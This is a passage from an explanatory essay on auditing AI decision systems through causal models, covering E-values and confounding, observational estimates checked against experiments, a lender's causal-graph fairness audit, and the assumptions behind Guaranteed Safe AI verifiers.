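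VanderWeele and Mathur are somewhat reassured by the E-values for confidence intervals, which had a median of 1.49 where authors thought confounding unlikely to matter and 1.28 where they thought it likely. But at least a quarter of the intervals in the first group had an E-value of 1, which means that they included no effect even before accounting for unmeasured confounding. VanderWeele and Mathur also suspect that authors report E-values mainly when they are large. Still, when Blum and colleagues matched 69 of the papers with others from the same journals that did not use E-values, 52 of the matched papers did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

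Some authors have used a fixed cut-off anyway. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, states that E-values above 1.25 generally indicate a causal effect. A 5% increase in risk would pass. *Too threatened to try*, which examines why scientists study some rays and skates less than others, is more careful. It adjusts for the known common causes and argues that no single unmeasured variable could plausibly reach its largest E-value, 18.04. This argument does not address Ioannidis's objection, which concerns many hidden causes acting together.

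In *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, Sjölander and Greenland (2022) used real records to show that both complaints can be right at once. Among 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, they compared the risk of a later psychiatric disorder between those who had taken certain painkillers before their diagnosis and those who had not. They assumed that 14 recorded characteristics, such as age and type of cancer, were the only common causes of painkiller use and psychiatric disorder. Adjusting for all 14 gave a risk ratio of 1.15, which they treated as the true value. Then they pretended that some of these characteristics were hidden.

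With all 14 characteristics hidden, the risk ratio was 1.24, only slightly too high, and its E-value was 1.79. Yet the hidden characteristics together had a strength of at least 9.9 in relation to the painkillers and 261 in relation to psychiatric disorders. Under Ding and VanderWeele's bound, the true ratio could be as low as 0.13. After adjustment for the five most influential characteristics, the bias was below 1%, but under the bound the true ratio could still be as low as 0.70. The strengths are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of characteristics, such as the patient profiles with the highest and lowest risk, even if hardly anyone has either.

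An expert asked whether the hidden causes could be stronger than 1.79 would have had to say yes, and the auditor might then have rejected a nearly correct estimate. Both sides of the dispute accept that E-values work best for a single known hidden cause. They disagree about how often researchers are in that position. Sjölander and Greenland think it is rare, because many causes related to lifestyle, income and genes nearly always go unrecorded, but they also think that adjusting for the main causes can make an estimate nearly right.

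So an auditor should ask experts both how common a hidden cause is and how strong it is. Suppose the ward doctors estimate that 30% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients were frail, and that frailty halves the chance of recovery. If the treatment did nothing, treated patients would still recover 0.85/0.75 = 1.13 times as often as untreated ones. Dividing the hospital's ratio of 2.125 by 1.13 leaves about 1.9. The doctors may misremember whom they treated, but the hospital could check their estimate by assessing the frailty of the next few hundred patients.

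Duarte's threshold of 26% is a share of people, so an expert may find it easier to judge than a strength of 3.7. The hospital's doctors could review a sample of old files and mark the patients whose treatment depended on something the doctors had not written down. If they marked far less than 26% of the sample, the auditor would have some reason to trust that the treatment helps.

### Estimates that experiments later checked

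Experts can be confident and wrong, so it helps to know how large the errors have been in cases where an experiment gave the answer. The best-known comparison uses National Supported Work, an American programme that gave up to a year of training in the 1970s to people with very poor job prospects. A lottery decided who took part. Robert LaLonde (1986) kept the men who had received the training but replaced the lottery's control group with men from two national surveys. He then tested whether the statistical methods of the time could recover the experimental result.

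The methods mostly failed to reproduce the experiment's result from survey data. In the experiment, which had 297 trained men and 425 controls, training raised yearly earnings by $886. Estimates from the survey data often implied that training greatly reduced earnings. The men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the experiment, so they were a poor guide to what the trained men would have earned without training. Tests of how well each model fitted the data gave little help in finding one that matched the experiment.

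In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) repeated the comparison with modern methods. They mainly used a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings are known, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. Several methods came close to this figure with the larger survey, but estimates from the smaller one ranged from $4 to $2,420. Imbens and Xu then dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group. This brought the estimates from the smaller survey closer together, but they were all negative, while the experimental effect for the remaining men was $306. Most modern estimates for LaLonde's original sample of men were also negative.

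In this case, stating the assumption did give a warning. The methods assume that trained men and survey men with the same recorded history would have earned the same without training. If so, they should also have earned the same in 1975, before the training began. LaLonde checked this and found large differences, and Imbens and Xu found them again with every modern method they tried. But the differences appeared even in the larger survey, where several estimates of the training's effect were close to the truth. A researcher without the experiment's results would have known to distrust all of the estimates, but not which were wrong or by how much.

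Drug studies have a better record. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) used American insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised drug trials. For each trial, they wrote a protocol that copied its patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as the claims allowed. Afterwards, they divided the studies into 16 that had imitated their trial closely and 16 that had not.

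| Measure of agreement | All 32 | 16 close imitations | 16 looser imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Claims estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

On the third measure, two unbiased studies of equal precision would agree only 83% of the time, because both contain random error. The close imitations therefore did about as well as unbiased studies would. The poor results of the looser imitations are harder to interpret, since a study of different patients or a different outcome can disagree with a trial without being biased.

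Anyone who compared a trial's protocol with the claims study could have seen these mismatches in advance. For instance, some trials started patients on the drug in hospital, where insurance claims do not record it. But the researchers sorted the studies after seeing the results, so the 94% describes these 16 studies and has not been tested on new ones. A claims study may also match its trial's design in every respect except random assignment. Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, warns that imitating a trial can make it harder to judge the strength and direction of the remaining confounding.

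Observational estimates of how hormone therapy after menopause affects heart disease are a well-known failure. In 2000, Francine Grodstein and colleagues reported that, among 70,533 women in the Nurses' Health Study, those taking hormones had 0.61 times the risk of major coronary heart disease. Two years later, the Women's Health Initiative published a trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo. The women on hormones had 1.29 times the risk of those on the placebo.

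In 1987, long before the trial, Diana Petitti and colleagues found that hormone users were also less likely to die from accidents, suicide or homicide. Hormones should not prevent such deaths, so the finding suggested that healthier women chose the therapy. But when Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records in 2008, they found that a different fault was important. The original study had compared women who were currently taking hormones with women who were not, which gave little weight to harm in the first months of use. The reanalysis instead compared women who had just started with women who had not. The risk for those starting was 1.42 times as high in the first two years, though the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 2.20, and about equal over the whole period. Hernán and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining disagreement with the trial came from differences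 in follow-up time and time since menopause.

The original estimate of 0.61 has an E-value of 2.7, well above the median that authors in Blum and colleagues' review found reassuring. But an E-value measures only how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away an estimate, and much of the error came from which women counted as users and from what date. Critics could foresee bias from healthier users because everyone knew the study assumed no such difference. They explained the timing problem mainly after the trial. A written account of when each woman entered the comparison might have revealed it, but a causal graph of health, hormones and heart disease would not have.

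The largest comparison is *Close Enough?* (2023), in which Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer used 663 Facebook experiments that randomly assigned which users could see an advertisement. They tried to recover the results without the random control groups, using more than 5,000 recorded features of each user. The table shows the median increase in three outcomes, from early steps such as viewing a page to final ones such as buying.

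| Outcome | Experiment | Machine-learning method | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method still overstated the typical effect by a factor of three to five. Gordon and others' earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments also found that adjusting for many recorded variables often failed to reproduce the experimental results.

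The direction of the error was easy to foresee, because Facebook's software tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, and they would have bought more even without it. The size of the error was harder to foresee, because an auditor who heard that the analysis adjusted for 5,000 features might well have expected little bias to remain.

The advertising results also show that an E-value is a poor guide to the likely error. An increase of 24% is a ratio of 1.24, the same as the unadjusted ratio in Sjölander and Greenland's data, so both have an E-value of 1.79. But the true ratio was 1.15 (by assumption) in the Swedish records and 1.05 for an advertising campaign with the median figures, so bias made up less than half of the apparent effect in the first case and most of it in the second.

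### How far the record applies to an AI system

The errors vary too much between fields for a single figure to serve as an allowance for bias in an AI system's world model. How people came to receive the treatment is a better guide. Facebook's software targeted users who seemed likely to respond, while many of the imitated drug trials compared two medicines that doctors prescribe to similar patients. If the hospital's doctors treated the patients they expected to benefit, the advertising errors are the more relevant comparison, and the auditor should be prepared for a large overestimate. A causal graph that shows what influenced treatment helps the auditor make this comparison, but a description of how the doctors chose patients helps more.

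The comparisons may make an AI system look safer than it is, because most of them concern one average effect at a time. A system that chooses among many treatments will tend to pick those whose benefits it overestimates. Suppose ten treatments have no effect, and the system's estimates of their effects have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The treatment with the highest estimate will then appear to raise the recovery rate by about 7.7 points on average.

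Estimates for individual patients are also harder to get right than averages. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of job training for men with different characteristics. The experimental data gave effects between −$236 and $3,817. With the larger survey as the control group, the effects ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, even though the same general approach had estimated the average well. A system that used the survey-based figures would have advised more than a quarter of the trained men against the programme. Dropping men without close counterparts narrowed the range to between −$2,877 and $5,758, still wider than the experimental one.

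An auditor can build a more relevant record by asking the system to predict the results of trials it has not seen. If the system includes a language model, the auditor should use trials that reported their results after its training ended, because earlier results may be in its training data. Suppose that in 20 such trials the system overestimated the benefit by 4 points on average, and its errors had a standard deviation of 6 points. For a new treatment with a predicted benefit of 36 points, the auditor might then expect about 32 and consider anything from 20 to 44 plausible.

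This is a form of behavioural testing, and it does not require the developer to disclose a causal model. But the range holds only if the new prediction resembles the 20 earlier ones, and a disclosed model can help the auditor decide whether it does. If the system based the earlier predictions on records in which the duty roster largely determined who was treated, and the new one on records in which doctors chose whom to treat by how frail each patient looked, the error could be much larger than any the auditor has seen.

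## A worked audit of a lender that declares its causal graph

The hospital's causal graph describes only patients. A lender that has to show its software does not discriminate can publish a graph that also includes the software's decisions. Some arrows in this graph are claims about applicants, and others are claims about the software. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) designed an audit around such a graph and tried it on simulated loan applications.

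Before deploying the software, the lender commits to a causal graph and labels each path from gender to the decision as allowed or forbidden. For example, it might allow gender to affect decisions through credit scores but forbid any direct effect. For each decision, the lender signs a record that contains the applicant's details, the outcome and a digital fingerprint of the graph. If the lender later swaps the graph, the fingerprints will not match. Kareem and Çeliktaş want this to stop lenders from waiting for a complaint and then claiming that the software relied on education or family status.

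The auditor calculates a harm rate, which is the share of decisions that change when gender acts only along forbidden paths:

harm rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[Dᵢ(man) ≠ Dᵢ(woman)]

Here N is the number of applicants. Dᵢ(man) is the decision that applicant i would receive if the forbidden paths carried the value "man" and every allowed variable kept its recorded value. The bracket equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a woman has a credit score of 630, and the lender has declared credit scores an allowed path. The auditor checks whether the software would have treated a man with the same score differently, even if she would have had a higher score as a man. A lender with a harm rate above 0.05 fails the audit.

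### Four simulated scenarios

Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated 10,000 applicants whose overall statistics roughly match figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority, a banking regulator. The women have credit scores about 50 points lower than men of the same age and slightly higher debts relative to income. The lender allows both variables to influence its decisions.

The paper compares the harm rate with two common fairness measures that need no graph. Demographic parity compares the approval rates of men and women. Equalised odds makes the comparison separately for applicants who would repay and those who would not. The table gives the results for 2,000 applicants kept out of the software's training data.

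| Scenario | Men approved | Women approved | Demographic parity gap | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added bias | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0.07 | 0.012 |
| Gender acts only through allowed variables | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0.07 | 0.000 |
| Direct penalty for women | 45.0% | 16.3% | 0.29 | 0.430 |
| Penalty for applicants over 55, as a proxy for gender | 30.6% | 20.9% | 0.10 | 0.386 |

The equalised odds gap was 0.18 with the direct penalty and 0.07 with the age penalty. In the second scenario, the gap in approvals arises only through variables the lender has declared allowed. The whole gap still counts against the lender under demographic parity, but not under the harm rate. But the paper's equations generate the same applicants and outcomes in the first two scenarios, so the simulation contains only three distinct cases.

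The reported harm rate of 0.386 for the age penalty is hard to accept. The simulation draws each applicant's age independently of gender, so changing an applicant's gender cannot change their age, and the harm rate along a path through age should be zero. The result is therefore not evidence that the method detects proxies.

The figure of 0.430 is also surprisingly high. If the software never treated a woman better than a man with the same record, and a better record always helped, then changing gender could reverse at most 28.7% of decisions, the whole gap in approvals. At least one of these conditions must therefore be false. A likely reason is that age and gender almost completely determine credit scores in the simulation. At 40, men score about 680 and women about 630, and nearly everyone is within a few points of those scores. A 40-year-old man with a score of 630 is unlike anyone in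 the training data, so the software's decision about him may be arbitrary. An auditor who changes one entry in a file should check that people like the resulting applicant exist.

Kareem and Çeliktaş also analysed 1,000 real credit records from Germany. They found a harm rate of 0.204 for the direct path from sex to the decision, compared with a demographic parity gap of 0.087, and concluded that the usual measures understate the harm. But the harm rate counts reversed decisions in both directions, while opposite reversals offset each other in the parity gap. If changing the sex on 100 files reverses 20 decisions, 14 of which had favoured men and 6 women, the harm rate is 0.20 and the effect on the approval gap is about 0.08. Nobody knows how much discrimination the German records contain, so nobody can use them to check which figure is more accurate.

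### One missing arrow

The harm rate depends on whether the lender's graph includes the forbidden path. Kareem and Çeliktaş repeated the calculation for the scenario with the direct penalty for women, using two faulty graphs.

| Graph | Harm rate | 95% confidence interval | Result at a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.430 | 0.419 to 0.441 | Fail |
| Arrow from gender to the decision left out | 0.012 | 0.008 to 0.018 | Pass |
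| One false arrow added | 0.445 | 0.434 to 0.456 | Fail |

The software is the same in every row and approves 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women. Leaving one arrow out of the graph changes the lender's result from a clear failure to a comfortable pass. The narrow confidence interval in the second row does not reflect this omission, because it accounts for chance in the choice of applicants but not for mistakes in the graph.

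The paper includes a sensitivity analysis, but it would not have caught the omission. Kareem and Çeliktaş added a hidden common cause to the scenario with the direct penalty and increased its strength in steps from 0 to 1.5. The lower confidence limit of the harm rate never fell below about 0.21, so the lender would fail even with strong hidden confounding. However, they kept the forbidden arrow in the graph throughout. Without that arrow, the graph contains no forbidden path, and the formula gives identical decisions for each applicant however strong the hidden cause is. A lender could therefore attach a sensitivity analysis to the faulty graph and report that its clean result was robust to hidden confounding.

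### Changing the recorded gender

An auditor who can run the software can find this kind of discrimination without a graph. The auditor changes the gender recorded in each file, leaves everything else alone, and counts the decisions that change. When the direct arrow is the only forbidden path, the harm rate is calculated in exactly this way. The auditor would therefore have found that 43% of decisions changed, whichever graph the lender had declared.

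The omission can also be tested. If gender has no direct effect on the decision, the software should approve men and women with the same age, credit score and debts equally often. The auditor could have checked this, and the audit failed because the auditor instead accepted the false assumption behind the missing arrow.

But a lender can defeat the gender-changing test by deleting gender from the software's inputs. The test then finds nothing, even if the software relies on other entries that reveal gender. In *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, Hansen and Loftus (2023) make the same criticism of popular charts that show how a system's output varies with each input. These charts cannot include a variable the system never receives, and they can hide discrimination that works through other variables.

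*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses a car insurance example to show that deleting the column can even create unfairness. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more but drive no more aggressively than others. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus one point if they belong to that group. An insurer that ignores race and sets prices by car colour will charge a group member with an aggressiveness of 2 as much as a driver outside the group with an aggressiveness of 3. An insurer that knows the driver's race can subtract the added point.

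*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025, revised 2026) measured how often tests that change only one entry miss indirect influence. The paper's tool, also called CAFÉ, checks whether a model still depends on a variable that its developer was supposed to remove. It changes the variable, uses a declared causal graph to recalculate everything downstream, and compares the model's predictions. In two simulated networks, 30 models were retrained without the variable, but 84% of its influence survived through other variables in one network and 93% in the other. Four tests that changed only the model's direct inputs flagged none of the 30 models. CAFÉ flagged all of them, and it flagged none of another 30 models that used neither the variable nor anything downstream of it.

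Mazhar and Galhotra also trained a model to predict people's incomes from American census records, then retrained it without the column for sex. Using CAFÉ, they estimated that 94% of the influence of sex remained, because another column recorded whether someone was a husband or a wife. This estimate depends on the causal order they assumed for the variables, which no experiment can confirm. But "husband" clearly reveals a person's sex, and the tests that changed only direct inputs showed no influence.

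### Counterfactual fairness and allowed paths

Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. For a prediction D, a person's group a, another group a′ and their other recorded details x, this means that

P(D = d if the group were a′ | x, a) = P(D = d if the group were a | x, a)

for every possible prediction d. To check this, an auditor uses the causal model to infer the person's background traits from the record, changes the group, recalculates everything the group affects, and compares the predictions. In the simulation, the 40-year-old woman with a score of 630 would have scored about 680 as a man. Counterfactual fairness therefore compares her with a man who scored 680, while the harm rate compares her with a man who scored 630.

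The lender's comparison is an example of path-specific fairness, which *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) developed for cases where only some of the effects of group membership on a decision are unfair. The next table compares the methods. A false alarm here means an alarm about influence the lender has labelled as allowed.

| Method | Software uses gender directly | Gender acts through a forbidden proxy | Gender acts only through allowed variables |
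|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the recorded gender | Catches it | Misses it | No alarm |
| Demographic parity or equalised odds | Usually catches it | Usually catches it | Often a false alarm |
| Counterfactual fairness, correct graph | Catches it | Catches it | False alarm |
| Harm rate, correct graph | Catches it | Catches it | No alarm |
| Harm rate, forbidden path left out | Misses it | Misses it | No alarm |

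The group comparisons can miss discrimination when effects along different paths cancel out. The entries for proxies assume that the auditor's causal model correctly describes how gender affects those proxies.

Whether an alarm in the last column is false depends on which causal paths are labeled as allowed. In the simulation's second scenario, the counterfactual fairness score was 0.06, just above the limit, while the harm rate was 0.000. With the same software and the same arrows, the lender passes only if credit scores count as an allowed path. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes path-specific fairness as a way to express the intuition that some influences of a sensitive attribute may be legitimate, but no data can show which ones are.

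Kusner and colleagues' discussion of loan defaults shows how difficult the labelling can be. A prejudiced employer turns down a qualified applicant, who then has no job and is more likely to default. If the lender labels employment as allowed, its software can refuse the loan and still have a harm rate of zero. If the lender labels it as forbidden, it loses information that predicts default. Kareem and Çeliktaş asked two experts to independently draw and label the arrows. Their agreement was 0.81 on the arrows and 0.74 on the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

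Counterfactual fairness avoids the labels but still requires judgement. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), someone has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes them close to the actual one.

### How much hidden causes and faulty records matter

Counterfactual fairness also relies on the assumption that the model leaves out no common causes. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) studied this assumption using data on American law students. They wanted to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test, fairly with respect to race. Their starting model assumes that race affects earlier grades and test scores, that earlier grades affect test scores, and that no hidden factor affects both earlier grades and test scores. The predictor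 uses only the part of those grades and scores that the model does not explain.

A second model keeps the same arrows but allows the unexplained parts to be correlated, as they would be if private tutoring raised both scores. Kilbertus and colleagues assumed this model was true and worked out how each student would have scored as a member of another racial group. They then averaged the squares of the resulting changes in the supposedly fair predictions.

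The unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, then stayed roughly level between about 0.1 and 0.9. So it would do little to reassure the auditor if an expert could confirm that the correlation was 0.2 and not 0.8. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the early jump reflects a slight misfit in their equations, so the same pattern may not appear elsewhere. Survey data on British health workers, with three variables, gave a similar curve.

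In both datasets, the unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that left it out. This suggests that an imperfect causal model can be better than none. But the comparison is loose, because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their output was from the fair predictor's, not by how much their predictions would change with race. Like the lender's sensitivity analysis, the study varied hidden causes but not the arrows between recorded variables.

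Measures that need no causal graph have a similar weakness, because they depend on the quality of the records. To calculate equalised odds, a lender has to know which applicants would have repaid, but it only observes repayment by those it approved. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, looked for such problems in the standard datasets for testing fairness methods.

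| Problem | Example | Share of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded outcome is only a stand-in for the real one | Performance reviews for the quality of an employee's work | 69% |
| The data leave out part of the population | Applicants the lender turned down | 85% |
| The organisation's other policies affect the outcome | Interest rates that make default more likely | 85% |
| All three | | 61% |

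Fawkes and colleagues used Duarte's autobounds software to calculate how far such problems could distort the usual measures. For a model trained on census data to satisfy equalised odds, they allowed up to 5% of recorded outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing. The largest possible gap then reached the maximum value of the measure, so the original score could not rule out even the worst result. Small error rates can matter this much because the errors may all fall in one small group. If only 40 of 1,000 applicants are women who defaulted, a 5% error rate means 50 wrong records, which could include all 40 women. This is a worst case, and knowing how the errors arose would narrow the range.

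Demographic parity was the most robust measure across 14 datasets, partly because it does not use the outcome. An auditor who distrusts the lender's repayment records can therefore still rely on the gap in approvals, but cannot tell from that gap which causal paths produced it.

In one example, Fawkes and colleagues show how an analyst can eliminate uncertainty from a result by deleting an arrow from the causal graph. American courts have used a risk score called COMPAS to predict reoffending, but the records include only offences that led to a conviction. If some reoffenders are not caught, the share of reoffenders whom a model wrongly rates as low risk could lie anywhere in a range. When Fawkes and colleagues removed the arrow from people's characteristics to whether their offences are recorded, the range shrank to a single value, however many offences went unrecorded. Removing the arrow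 assumes that, within each racial group, every reoffender is equally likely to be caught. They warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security and, like Manski, advise starting with the weakest assumptions.

### Who should draw the graph

A lender that wants to pass the audit has a reason to leave out the arrow that would make it fail. The lender can study its own software before it commits to a graph, so requiring it to commit in advance does not remove that reason. The digital fingerprint proves only that the graph has not changed since the lender committed to it.

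Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019), in *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, calculated how far an analyst can mislead an audience by choosing the graph without altering any data. Suppose the analyst wants to show that X affects Y, although the two are uncorrelated. The analyst picks a third variable M and declares the chain X → M → Y. Under this graph, the correlation between X and Y is the product of the correlation between X and M and the correlation between M and Y. If X and Y are really uncorrelated, the squares of these two correlations cannot add up to more than 1, so their product is at most 0.5. With a chain of n variables, the largest false correlation is

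(cos(90° / (n − 1)))ⁿ⁻¹

which gives 0.65 for four variables and 0.87 for ten, and approaches 1 as the chain grows.

Analysts can come close to the limit with real data. In World Health Organization data, the correlation between a country's urban population and its rate of liver cancer deaths among men is 0.05. Eliaz and colleagues raised the estimate to 0.43 by adding coal consumption as an intermediate variable, which also gave them a plausible story about pollution. A lender could likewise choose an allowed variable that appears to account for a gap between men and women.

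An auditor who can see the graph can test this story. The chain implies that urban population and cancer deaths are unrelated among countries with the same coal consumption. But the published correlations imply that the correlation between them, with coal consumption held fixed, is about −0.67 or lower, which contradicts the graph. Eliaz and colleagues suggest requiring such tests and limiting how complicated an analyst's model may be.

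Tests cannot settle every dispute over an arrow in the graph. Suppose the lender's software uses job tenure, which tends to be shorter for women, and the lender draws no arrow from gender to tenure because it attributes the difference to a hidden common cause. Neither changing the gender in a file nor measuring the association between gender and tenure will show whether the lender is right. Mazhar and Galhotra acknowledge that CAFÉ does not test paths missing from the graph, and that they did not try graphs with errors chosen to deceive.

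Their defence of a declared graph is that the result rests on "an assumption a practitioner can read and dispute". Tests without a graph also rest on causal assumptions. Changing only the recorded gender assumes that gender affects none of the other inputs, while comparing approval rates treats every association with gender as an effect of it. The defence is good when someone has the knowledge and opportunity to object, but being readable adds little if only the lender and a friendly consultant have read the graph.

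When Mazhar and Galhotra tested CAFÉ with a false arrow from the removed variable to something the model used, the tool raised false alarms on 93% of the innocent models in one network and 80% in the other. But extra arrows never caused it to miss a model that still used the variable. These results suggest that an auditor could start with every arrow that the order of events permits and ask the lender to justify each one it wants to remove. The lender should still help identify arrows, because it knows how it calculates the inputs. If its code computes a variable from marital status, the arrow between them is certain.

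Adding arrows is a safe policy in CAFÉ because the tool treats every path as forbidden. In the lender's audit, paths that the lender labels as allowed do not count towards the harm rate, so a lender barred from deleting an arrow could instead label the path containing it as allowed. The lender should therefore not have the final say on the labels, which depend on what the law and the public will accept, not on how the software works. A regulator could set them for all lenders after hearing from both lenders and applicants.

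People outside the company may also notice what its records leave out. In a hiring simulation by Hansen and Loftus, 63% of one gender group apply for a job but only 23% of the other, so data on applicants misrepresent the people looking for work. A lender's graph may similarly omit the decision to apply, even though women who expect a refusal may never apply. The lender also should not choose which files the auditor examines. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can pick a sample that looks representative and passes a fairness test even though its full data would fail.

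When the lender and its critics cannot agree on an arrow, the auditor can calculate the harm rate with and without it. In the simulation with the direct penalty for women, the results would be 0.430 and 0.012, on opposite sides of the limit of 0.05. The auditor would then know that the verdict depends on that arrow and could settle the disagreement by changing the gender on a few hundred files.

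## AI systems designed around an explicit world model

The lender's software made its decisions without using the causal graph the lender published. Some researchers propose instead building AI systems that may act only if calculations on an explicit world model show that the action is safe enough. An auditor would then have less reason to doubt that the disclosed model affects the system's decisions. But a false assumption in the model could still allow the system to take a harmful action.

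### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts a bound on the probability that it does. The AI system itself can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them.

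In the hospital, the specification might require that no recommendation lower a patient's chance of recovery. The world model would be the causal graph with its probabilities, and the verifier would check the recommendation for every possible patient file. Without a world model, the verifier could check only how outputs relate to inputs, for instance that the software never recommends penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy.

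Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully. The hospital examples are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A network that copies doctors' past decisions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts how each patient will fare |
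| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science | Software that proposes many graphs and weighs them |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | The developer's graph, after doctors have reviewed every arrow |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | A proven simplification of the body's chemistry |
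| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The rule about recorded allergies |

Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that current learned world models predict well but often leave out the assumptions and causal relationships that a safety claim depends on. The hospital's graph could reach level 3, a high grade, even though the doctors who audited it could not rule out an unrecorded factor that affects both treatment and recovery.

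### How an untestable assumption enters the guarantee

The hypothetical drug described earlier looked beneficial because doctors mostly gave it to patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Given a causal graph with no hidden common cause, a verifier would prove that treating everyone raises survival by 42 percentage points, when it would actually lower survival by 15. The proof would contain no mistake, because it only establishes what follows from the model.

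Call a model adequate if it is close enough to the truth for the verifier's conclusion to hold. Harm can occur with an adequate model or with an inadequate one, so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | model adequate) + P(model inadequate)

Suppose the verifier proves that the risk is at most one in a million if the model is adequate, and there is a 1% chance that the model is inadequate. The bound on the total risk is then 1.0001%, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is inadequate. Tightening the proven limit to one in a billion would leave the total at about 1%, while halving the chance that the model is inadequate would roughly halve it.

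The second term overstates the risk, since a system with an inadequate model may do no harm. But even if only one in a thousand inadequate models led to harm, this would add a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the risk the verifier calculated.

The 1% is also hard to justify because it rests on someone's judgement. A track record could help. If 300 comparable models had all proved adequate in experiments, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1%. A bound of one in a million would require three million such models.

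Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that errors in the model weaken the guarantee. They calculate that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a specification proved for n steps will hold with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this minimum is 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000. They suggest that developers could approve a system for a limited period and then verify it again.

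Shorter periods help with errors that arise over time, such as those caused by a change in the kinds of patients a hospital admits. But if the graph omitted a common cause from the start, verifying the system against it every month would repeat the mistake. Every hospital using the graph would also share the error. If 100 hospitals used one graph with a 1% chance of being inadequate, there would be a 1% chance that the guarantee was void in all 100 and a 99% chance of no failures from this cause.

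Better AI tools may make the first term easy to reduce. *Safeguarded AI* is the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on these ideas. In it, Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions. People will need to check those especially carefully.

### Whether a world model can be accurate enough

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI argue that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the physical world precisely enough to prove things about them. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a verifier that approves a DNA sequence for manufacture only if the risk of harmful uses is below some limit. The critics reply that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body infected with it. In 2022, a leading simulation covered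 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Supporters answer that the model does not have to be exact as long as its errors overstate the risk. To rule out infection, a verifier could reject every sequence unless it is clear that none of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a human body.

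The supporters are right that a safe limit can be much easier to calculate than an exact prediction, but the limit is safe only if the model includes every route to harm. The protein check relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a sequence can hurt someone only by getting into cells on its own. As the critics note, someone could instead use gene-editing tools to insert a sequence into a cell's DNA. A more cautious protein calculation would not cover that route.

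Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is plausible for deliberate plans, but a system without an accurate model can still do harm by accident, as when it recommends a bad drug because of confounded records. People may also be unable to read an accurate model inside an AI system.

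They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. But writing the model down reduces the second term of the bound only if someone then finds and corrects an error.

People are especially hard to model. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a model used to veto an AI system's actions must cover human society as well as physics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could list a range of possible human behaviours and have the verifier check the specification for each, without predicting which will occur. The hospital might allow for any share of its patients, from none to all, ignoring the software's advice. The guarantee would still fail if patients did something nobody had listed, such as exaggerating their symptoms to get the treatment.

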